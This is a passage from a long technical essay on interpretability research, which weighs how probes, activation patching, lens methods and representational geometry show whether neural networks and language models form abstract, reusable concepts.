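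The labels can also move the layout toward or away from the grid. In neural collapse, the class averages end up equally far apart, as they are at k = 1. If each of the four objects has its own label, complete collapse therefore gives a parallelism score of exactly 0, so training that makes the network ever more certain can remove the common shape direction. If the same network has to output shape and colour as two separate answers, the labels favour the grid.

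*How are linear representations learned* makes this precise for a simplified case, a two-layer network without non-linear units that minimises squared error. Let νₓ measure how strongly the particular combination of shape and colour affects the inputs, relative to shape alone, and let ν_y be the same ratio for the targets. In the coordinates used above, this ratio is k². The parallelism score at the end of training is

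(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Giving each of the four objects its own label makes ν_y = 1. The final score is then 0 if νₓ is also 1, and 1/3 if νₓ is 0.25. With one target for shape and another for colour, ν_y is 0, so the final score is 1 for any νₓ.

A high score for a property included in the labels is therefore weak evidence for the abstraction account, because training may have imposed it. The digit network, for example, had to report both of the properties that turned out to be abstract. Bernardi and colleagues provide better evidence from a network that learned a simulated version of the monkeys' task from rewards. Neither its inputs nor its outputs stated the context explicitly, but context became abstract in the last layer in a considerable fraction of training runs. The task still rewarded the network for tracking context, though, so the result doesn't show that networks form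 abstractions they have no use for.

### Is a direction enough for a concept?

A sceptic can object that these criteria are too weak to show that a network has a concept. A display connected to a thermometer and a humidity sensor could show each reading as +1 or −1. Its four possible outputs form a perfect grid, so "hot" has a parallelism score of 1 across dry and humid days. Reversing the temperature value would even change a "hot" warning light as a simple algorithm predicts. Yet nobody would say that the display has the concept of heat. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues mention that shallow networks trained on text place "king" and "queen" in the same relation as "man" and "woman", but this doesn't prove that the networks know what a monarch is.

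Philosophers have proposed more demanding criteria. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, stable "bridge principles" that connect the model to the target, and reliable predictions that come from the model rather than from luck or memorisation. Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet these conditions, but only in a fractured way. Their representations do not match the domain's natural variables well, and their competence consists largely of fragments that each work locally. The patchwork network, which has separate rules for each background, is similar.

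The sceptic is right that parallel directions are not sufficient for a concept, but the abstraction account does not require concepts in that sense. It differs from the constraint account on whether near-certain answers depend on general properties that carry over between contexts. Parallelism, cross-condition generalisation and interventions are directly relevant to that question, however we define "concept".

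The sensor display also starts with its grid in place, because each sensor already measures one property. An image classifier starts from pixels, none of which represents shape, so its layers have to construct any common direction. Researchers can check whether the layers have done so by comparing the score in a deep layer with the scores for the raw input and for the same layer before training. In the digit experiment, the pixels showed no grouping by odd and even beyond accidental similarities between particular digits, and the separation emerged across the two hidden layers.

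The layouts also give different results when a maximum-margin shape classifier is trained on every object except the blue circle. On the grid, the classifier puts the boundary at zero on the first number and classifies the blue circle correctly. In the one-hot layout, the blue circle activates a unit that was inactive for all the training objects, so training provides no evidence about that unit. The classifier labels the blue circle a square because it was trained on two kinds of square and only one kind of circle. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) proposes that parallel representations similarly allow people to apply familiar rules in new combinations. Elimination among known combinations gives no reason to expect success on a new one, so tests on new combinations can count for or against the abstraction account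 without settling what a concept is.

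## What do probes and interventions show?

A linear probe that reads a property accurately from a layer shows that a weighted sum of the layer's values can extract the property, but not that the network uses it. In the grid layout, one number encodes an object's shape and the other its colour. If the network only has to name the shape, its output step can give the colour number a weight of zero. A colour probe would then be 100% accurate, although erasing the colour would not change any answer.

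Real models may contain information that they don't use, such as the signs of correctness that Liu and colleagues read from Llama 2 13B's activations. Failed probes are also hard to interpret, because the layer may encode the property non-linearly. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

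A probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they made a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled "adverb". Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

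| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. But simple probes can miss information. Probes with a hidden layer found the word that each word depends on grammatically 92.3% of the time, while a simpler probe without one did so 89.0% of the time.

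Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and almost as accurate on a network with untrained layers (96.3%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0), and lowest on the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to recover near the input.

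*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes what control tasks measure, because their random labels do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for the task only memorises which label goes with each word. The paper instead proposes *control functions*, which alter the representation rather than the labels.

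*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt, because the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on random labels depending on the layer. The control therefore also measures how easily a probe can recognise words from the layer.

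Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. Some researchers now design the control around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores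 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Larger combinations in deeper layers

If deeper layers represent more abstract things, probes for relations should peak in later layers than probes for single objects. A study posted on an online forum tested this by giving very short texts to Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and training a probe on each layer's activations.

| What the probe had to read | Example | Layers where accuracy peaked |
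|---|---|---|
| A property of one item | Whether "an apple" is edible | 2–7 |
| A relation between two items | Whether an animal would eat a food | 8–12 |
| An analogy between four items | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

For the analogies, the probe had to tell valid texts from ones with the last two words swapped ("a chicken and an egg"), which requires information about all four words. For the eating relation, the probe was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse. It still performed above chance, so it was not just matching particular animals to particular foods.

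The order fits the abstraction account, but the author reports exceptions to a steady hierarchy. Accuracy for single items rose again in the last layers. When about 100 words of filler followed the short text, the probes could still read the original items and relations from the last word, but accuracy peaked in deeper layers than before. Filler doesn't make the relation between two items more abstract, so deep layers must also store compressed information about earlier text.

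In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy for relations and analogies peaked at layers 12–16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25–33. Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek V2.5 did not. The later peak in the 70B model, at 31–41% of total depth, matches the small model's peak for two-item relations (29–43%), but the early peak does not.

This is an informal study, and its author had not released the code. It reports no control tasks, so differences between layers could partly reflect how easy their activations are to classify. The gap between relations and analogies is only a few layers. The peaks show where a probe can best read the information, which may not be where the model uses it.

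### Swapping roles in an abstract rule

*Activation patching* means copying part of a network's activations from one run into another, as in the hierarchical equality example. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used it in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study how Llama 3 70B follows a pattern. Each prompt gave two examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and the first two tokens of a third example. The tokens were arbitrary, so the model could not rely on familiar associations between them. It completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

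For example, "cat sun cat" follows ABA and "sun cat cat" follows ABB. Both have "cat" as the third word, but it repeats the first word in ABA and the second in ABB. To patch the model, researchers could copy the activations at the third word from the ABB run into the ABA run. If those activations encode only "cat", the answer should stay the same. If they encode the word's role in the pattern, the model should switch to completing ABB.

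The score for this effect is the change in the gap between two logits:

s = (z′_B − z′_A) − (z_B − z_A)

Here A is the original answer, B is the answer that the other rule requires, and the primes mark logits after patching. If patching changes A's logit from 9 to 5 and B's from 4 to 8, the score is (8 − 5) − (4 − 9) = 8.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions:

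1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* work out which earlier token the last token of each example repeats, and represent it as an A or a B.
2. In intermediate layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has that role in the unfinished example and raise its logit.

Removing the highest-scoring heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of the model's heads were gone.

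This is good evidence that the network computes and uses a general property. The last step only eliminates one of two candidate tokens, as a defender of the constraint account could point out, but the model eliminates it using a role that applies to tokens of any meaning. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads also contained some information about the particular tokens. The patching experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it fails.

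### Equal accuracy with different mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a version of this task with one example per prompt. Webb also worked on the Llama study. At the last token of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one rule and added the average for the other. They then measured the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the network gave the other rule's answer.

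One experiment varied the bias, meaning how much a token's identity revealed about its role. With no bias, any token could be an A or a B. With full bias, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could tell the rule from the third token without comparing it with the others. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was near its maximum at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no bias to almost zero with full bias.

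These networks resemble the general and patchwork networks described at the start. They were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of input, but only those trained without bias clearly relied on a role independent of the token. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained with full bias also failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles. Networks with larger vocabularies passed this test even after biased training, perhaps because comparing tokens is easier than memorising thousands of roles.

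More varied training data generally raised the flip rate. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 and unbiased roles, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten. The architecture mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention reached 100%. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without the role and developed the role only after much more training. So whether a network forms such an abstraction can depend on whether its data allow an easier solution.

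Like Llama, the small networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule without the other two groups of heads, by gradually rotating the representation of the query.

### Concepts that a model has not put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations of words that a model could say but has not yet said. Their *Jacobian lens* corrects the logit lens for changes of format between layers, using the matrix

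J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

where h_l is the model's running vector at layer l. Each entry is the rate at which a small change in one number at layer l changes a number in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average these rates over positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. The readout is then

p = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

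If J_l leaves the vector unchanged, this readout is the logit lens. In the Paris and Rome example, J_l would include the swap of coordinates, so the readout would show "Paris" at the middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the final answer early instead of the steps before it.

They tested whether the concepts in these readouts affect the answers by swapping concepts inside Anthropic's Claude models. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is not in the prompt. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, a swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku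 4.5.

The spider direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer.

The researchers also tested whether one representation serves many purposes. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same for other countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The abstraction account predicts this kind of reuse, but it was far from universal.

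Another experiment shows that a probe may reveal little about what a model uses. For each unspoken concept, Gurnee and colleagues computed a probe direction, which was the average activation over prompts that imply the concept minus the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a combination of Jacobian-lens directions, which held only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%. Most of what the probe direction contained therefore had little independent effect on these answers.

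Whether a model uses a readable concept can also depend on the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author in that language, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language or author the model named on nearly every trial. The swap had almost no effect on detecting a switch or on continuing the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in another way that the swap does not change.

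### When an ambiguous word settles

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model an artificially ambiguous word. They mixed the input vectors of two country names,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

and put the mixture into ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They repeated this for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, moving α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B to its value for pure A, which does not require the lens.

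In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold value of α. This resembles the restoring functions in stacked majority votes. Both accounts apply here, since the network largely eliminates one interpretation and leaves a concept that later layers can use for many different questions. But the choice can be arbitrary when the mixture is equal, because only the surrounding sentence and the model's own biases then favor either country.

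Some correct answers don't depend on these representations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated step, but hardly changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so other abstractions may have survived the removal.

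Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to consciously accessible thoughts, but the swaps are informative even if that comparison is wrong. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiments on Claude's internal activations, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### One concept in several languages

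Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku relies partly on shared features to answer the same question in English, French and Chinese. A model like the patchwork network would use separate rules for each language. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in the three languages and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. Features for smallness and for opposites were common to all three, while others determined the language of the reply. Replacing the shared features changed the answer in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

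The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trend in individual neurons, with newer generations of models sharing a larger proportion of them between languages. Switching off shared neurons harms performance disproportionately more than switching off neurons exclusive to one language. This is evidence that the models use the shared neurons, but a neuron could be shared simply because it does something basic that every task needs. Replacing one concept with another is a more specific test.

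Gurnee and colleagues did this for a question in Chinese. Asked for the opposite of 小 (small), Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 (big), and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 (long). They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". More cautiously, the direction may represent size in no particular language, and the nearest label in the lens's vocabulary may be an English word. On either reading, the model used a representation that was not specific to Chinese. It would not need one just to rule out Chinese words. However, this is a single example, and the swap tests described earlier often failed.

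### When any algorithm fits any network

Interventions have a weakness similar to that of overly powerful probes. The test for causal abstraction depends on how researchers translate activations into new coordinates and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, this test can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

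1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input exactly. An unrestricted translation can therefore act as a look-up table that maps each input's activations to the correct value of the algorithm's variable and stores that value where the researchers can change it. After they change it, the reverse translation can produce activations that lead the network to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network then passes the test because of computation done by the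 translation. Sutter and colleagues describe such a translation as an extreme form of overfitting.

They also showed that trained translations can come close to this. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. When the translation was complex enough, the results of interventions matched the algorithm's predictions perfectly, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

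The test is much more informative when the translation must be linear. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, linear translations improved along with its accuracy, while complex ones worked almost perfectly throughout. In a smaller network trained on the hierarchical equality task, the relevant variables could be located in all three layers with complex translations, but mainly in the first two with linear ones.

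But networks may not store everything linearly, so a linear test can miss a real variable, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Restricting the test to linear translations also doesn't fully prevent false matches, since these translations sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task.

Testing on new cases helps because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, not that researchers can learn one that generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex translations performed poorly on the new names. Researchers can also repeat the test on an untrained network, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes.

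The theorem casts less doubt on the other interventions described here, because none of them is flexible enough to act as a look-up table for the task. Yang and colleagues copied activations without translating them. Li and Webb added the difference between two averages and tested it on fresh tokens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped two directions computed from the model's general behaviour, without training them to produce the desired answers.

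### Texture and shape

Researchers can also change the input to find out which cues determine a network's classification. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Training on images with altered textures made the networks rely more on shape. For several years, many researchers took the networks' reliance on texture to mean that such networks recognise objects mainly by their surfaces, which fitted Brendel and Bethge's results with scrambled photographs.

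The measure compares only the answers that match one of the two cues. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 such images and gives the texture's class for 120, the shape's class for 30 and another class for the rest. Its texture preference is 80%, but it gave the texture's class for only 12% of the images. A preference measured on conflicting cues also doesn't show how much the network needs either cue in an ordinary photograph, where they agree.

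In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time (shape, texture or colour) and measured how much performance fell. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours within a small part of the image, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. Networks for medical imaging relied more on colour, and those for remote sensing relied more on texture.

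A network's use of local shape is compatible with both accounts. The network could add up evidence from an ear and a muzzle, as BagNet does with image patches, and rule out other breeds without representing the whole animal. Or it could represent "pointed ear" in a form that works for any breed and background. Removing a cue from the image shows that the network depends on it, but not whether the network encodes it the same way across contexts.

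## What does the geometry of representations show?

The parallelism score, which is 1 when a property has the same direction in every context, can change greatly during training. An exact theory now predicts how it changes in a simplified kind of network. Measurements in real networks fit some of the theory's predictions, but they are much more open to dispute than the theory itself.

### Why the score can rise and then fall

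*How are linear representations learned* analyses a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear units, and assumes that its output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Two quantities then determine the parallelism score for shape. One is λ_S, the strength of shape in the hidden layer. The other is λ_SC, the strength of the particular combination of shape and colour, which the third coordinate of the distorted grid encoded. The score is

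(1 − r) / (1 + r), where r = λ_SC / λ_S

Each strength λ grows at the rate

dλ/dt = 2γλab / (1 + γλ)²

Here a and b are the strengths of the same component in the inputs and in the targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on large output weights is weaker. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so λ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ab. Once λ is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to ab/λ. It is then λ² that grows steadily, which makes λ proportional to √(ab). The ratio r therefore settles at

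s = √(νₓν_y)

where νₓ and ν_y are the ratios of combination to shape in the inputs and the targets. This is where the end-of-training score given earlier, (1 − s)/(1 + s), comes from.

The score doesn't climb smoothly to this endpoint. Suppose that νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 1, for a final score of 1/3, and that both strengths start at 0.0001, in units where γ is 1. The theory then gives:

| Training time (1 = shape reaches strength 1) | Shape | Combination | Parallelism score |
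|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| 2.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| 445 | 100 | 49 | 0.34 |

Shape grows four times as fast as the combination in the exponential stage, so the hidden layer soon looks like a nearly perfect grid. Then shape slows down and the combination catches up. Smaller initial weights lengthen the exponential stage and bring the peak closer to 1. For any fixed amount of training, small enough initial weights keep the grid nearly perfect until the end, so it looks permanent even though more training would change it.

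A high score in a trained network may therefore reflect a temporary stage of training rather than its end result. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small transformers, where grouping by colour and shape peaked early in training and later weakened.

### What depth and non-linear units do

In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final ratio in the last hidden layer becomes

s = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

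This is an average of the two ratios that leans further towards the targets as the network gets deeper.

| Hidden layers | Score if νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 1 | Score if νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.60 |

Depth raises the parallelism score only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs. In the middle column, where every object has its own label, extra layers move the score towards 0, which is also the score under complete neural collapse. So even in this theory, extra layers make the last hidden layer more like the targets, whether or not the targets are abstract, and do not create abstraction by themselves.

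Within one such network, each layer multiplies the ratio of combination to shape by the same factor. He and Su found a similar regularity in how real networks separate classes, but the theory doesn't explain their finding, because it assumes that all layers contribute equally.

Non-linear units weaken parallelism. *How are linear representations learned* proves that, in very wide layers, the parallelism score just after the non-linear step is never further from zero than the score just before it. The proof covers the leaky ReLU (which includes the ordinary ReLU) and the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh.

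The loss can be large. Feed the perfect grid into a very wide layer with random weights. Before the non-linear step, two objects that share one property have uncorrelated activations, and opposite objects, such as the red square and the blue circle, have exactly opposite ones. Measure similarity as the average product of two objects' activations, divided by the same average for one object with itself. Setting the negative values to zero raises the first similarity from 0 to 1/π and the second from −1 to 0. The parallelism score falls from 1 to

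(1/π − 0) / (1 − 1/π) ≈ 0.47

In return, a weighted sum of these ReLU activations can separate the exclusive-or classes, which is impossible on the flat grid. The theorem compares only the input and output of one non-linear step, and the next layer's weights may restore what that step removed.

ReLU networks depend more on their inputs than linear ones do. With separate targets for shape and colour, a linear network always ends with a score of 1. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, and under some further symmetry assumptions, the paper shows that this happens only if νₓ is at most 1. Its formula gives a score of 0 when νₓ is about 3.5, and the score approaches −1 as νₓ grows. (Inputs like these are unusual, because the shape directions for red and blue objects already point partly in opposite directions.)

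### The score in trained networks

None of these proofs covers a deep non-linear network of ordinary width, so the researchers ran experiments on small residual networks. They trained the networks on computer-generated images of red and blue cubes and spheres from the *3dshapes* dataset, in which the floors, walls, sizes and orientations varied. The final score rose as they increased the number of residual blocks from two to eight. In the eight-block networks, the score also rose from block to block, and smaller initial weights produced a higher peak during training. The theory had predicted the direction of all three effects.

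But the targets in these experiments included shape and colour, so training pushed the networks to separate those properties. DINOv3, a large vision transformer that learned from images without labels, is a better test because nobody trained it to report shape. Its score for shape on the same images also rose through its 24 blocks. The researchers then replaced the non-linear function in each block, one block at a time, with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The score after the altered block always rose or stayed the same.

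Researchers tested 18 pairs of languages in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, using 80 word pairs for each. For English and Spanish, for example, they checked whether the difference between the representations of "water" and "agua" points the same way as the difference between those of "man" and "hombre". The average score was only 0.21. Making the last block's feed-forward step linear raised the average to 0.24, and the score rose for all 18 language pairs. Probes trained on 40 of the word pairs to tell two languages apart were right 94.4% of the time on the other 40, and 95.3% after the change.

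These figures show that a probe can transfer very well even when parallelism is low. Each difference between two words includes a part specific to those words, and a probe trained on 40 pairs can average most of it out, so a low parallelism score is weak evidence against a shared direction. The intervention doesn't show that Gemma uses the direction, because the researchers measured the parallelism score and a probe's accuracy, not the model's answers.

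### Rules that reverse without warning

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and language models a task that depends on a property outside the output labels. On each trial, the participant answered "left" or "right" to one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq". A correct answer earned $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the task switched without warning between two hidden contexts, which reversed the correct answer for all four words.

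Someone who memorises each word separately has to relearn all four after a switch, whereas someone who has worked out that the rules reverse together can, after one mistake, answer correctly for words that have not yet appeared since the switch. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first such word, across all switches, was significantly above chance.

They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Only 16.2% of the sessions showed inference, and the share was higher for larger models. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than the open ones, and people did better than the models.

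The size of the human advantage is hard to interpret. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80%, while the models only had to beat chance on the trials just before each switch. A person who needed one mistake to relearn each word would make about four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials, for an accuracy of 83%. The 80% cutoff probably excluded anyone slower, and those people are the least likely to show inference.

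In the sessions with inference, accuracy after one mistake recovered to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Zeng and Wang call the two curves strikingly similar, but their selection rule produces much of the similarity. In a session with 12 switches, for example, a participant had to answer at least 10 of 12 correctly to pass the significance test.

The comparison of representations is more informative. Zeng and Wang recorded the models' activations on correct trials and tested whether a context probe trained on some words worked on others. They also calculated the parallelism score for context across words. Just before the next word appeared, they found:

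| Layers | Probe accuracy on other words, no inference | Probe accuracy on other words, inference | Parallelism, no inference | Parallelism, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 69% | 71% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Middle third | 75% | 81% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Upper third | 85% | 93% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Probes decode context more accurately in deeper layers, and more accurately still in the sessions with inference. These scores are not yet a real test of generalisation, because activations recorded before a word appears cannot depend on which word it will be. A probe that works at all should therefore work equally well whichever word comes next. The scores mostly measure how strongly context affects the activations compared with everything else that varies.

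The comparison is more informative after the word has appeared, because the word's identity could then interfere with the encoding of context. In the upper third of the layers, the probe was right on other words 81% of the time in sessions without inference and 92% of the time in sessions with it. Parallelism rose from 0.45 without inference to 0.53 with it. The word's identity was almost perfectly readable in both kinds of session, and its parallelism score was above 0.95 in both when the researchers combined all the layers. The difference between sessions was therefore specific to context, rather than a general difference in how orderly the representations were. The task requires context, but it never appears in the answer.

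Some of this difference may come from comparing different models. Larger models showed inference more often, so they must have contributed more of the successful sessions. The significance tests shuffled sessions without accounting for which model produced them. Zeng and Wang also compared correct and mistaken trials within the successful sessions, which reduces this problem. Parallelism for context was lower on the mistaken trials, much as Bernardi and colleagues found lower cross-condition generalisation before their monkeys made errors.

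Both accounts can describe what the successful models did. One mistake rules out one of two sets of answers, which is elimination. But the models made the mistake on one word and then corrected their answers for the others, so something general has to connect the words. That might be a representation of context or a search of the text. After the first few switches, the prompt contains earlier stretches under both contexts, and a model could find one that matches the latest line and copy its answers.

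### Does the geometry cause the inference?

Zeng and Wang did two experiments to find out. In one, they trained the open models to predict the answers and outcomes in sessions with different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Over all layers, cross-condition generalisation for context rose from 59% to 67%, and parallelism from 0.48 to 0.64. These figures and the next ones measure generalisation across answers and rewards instead of across words. The training changed behaviour and geometry together, so we can't tell which depended on the other, or whether both depended on something else.

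The other experiment trained the geometry directly, using no language-modelling loss, only a penalty on directions that were not parallel. For example, the difference between the two contexts when the answer is "left" and the reward is $25 had to point the same way as the difference when the answer is "right" and the reward is $5. The penalty treated answers and rewards the same way. Inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions, a 2.7-fold increase, and accuracy on the first unseen word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%.

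The effect depended on depth. Applying the penalty only to the lower third of the layers raised accuracy by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it only to the middle third raised accuracy by 17 points, and applying it only to the upper third raised it by 21. This difference between layers makes it unlikely that any extra training would have helped as much.

Because this intervention changed the models' answers, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the penalty may have taught the models to identify the context and the answer, with parallel directions as a by-product. To calculate it, Zeng and Wang sorted the activations by the true context, the correct answer and the true reward on each trial. A model could not make its "left" and "right" activations differ in a consistent direction without working out which answer was correct. The paper describes the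 method as needing no additional annotations, but the true labels are annotations, even if a simulated task generates them automatically.

Two controls would help to separate these explanations. The first is to train the same layers on the same labels to encode context and answer accurately, without requiring parallel directions. If inference improved just as much, parallelism would not be the cause. The second is to keep the model's weights fixed and rotate the context direction for one word away from the others, while keeping context equally readable for every word. If geometry matters, inference should then fail for that word. Without such tests, the experiment supports the claim that including geometry in training can improve inference, but not the title's broader claim that the geometry supports inference.

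### More dimensions in the middle of a language model

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that representations need more dimensions in the layers where language models seem to work out what a text means. If abstraction meant steadily discarding detail, representations should need fewer dimensions in deeper layers. The researchers gave five open models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. At every layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's representations from distances to near neighbours, as in the studies of image networks.

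In four of the models, the estimate began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it peaked at layers 17 to 23. The peak was absent in untrained networks and grew during training. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the estimate stayed low throughout, so the peak depends on structure in the language and not just on the number of different words.

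Probes recovered less information about the length of a passage as the dimension rose. Information about which words the passage contained fell in the early layers and partly returned later. Meanwhile, probes became better at detecting whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether it described events in a plausible order. Their accuracy was at or near its maximum within the peak in dimension, as was the accuracy of classifiers for toxic comments and film review sentiment.

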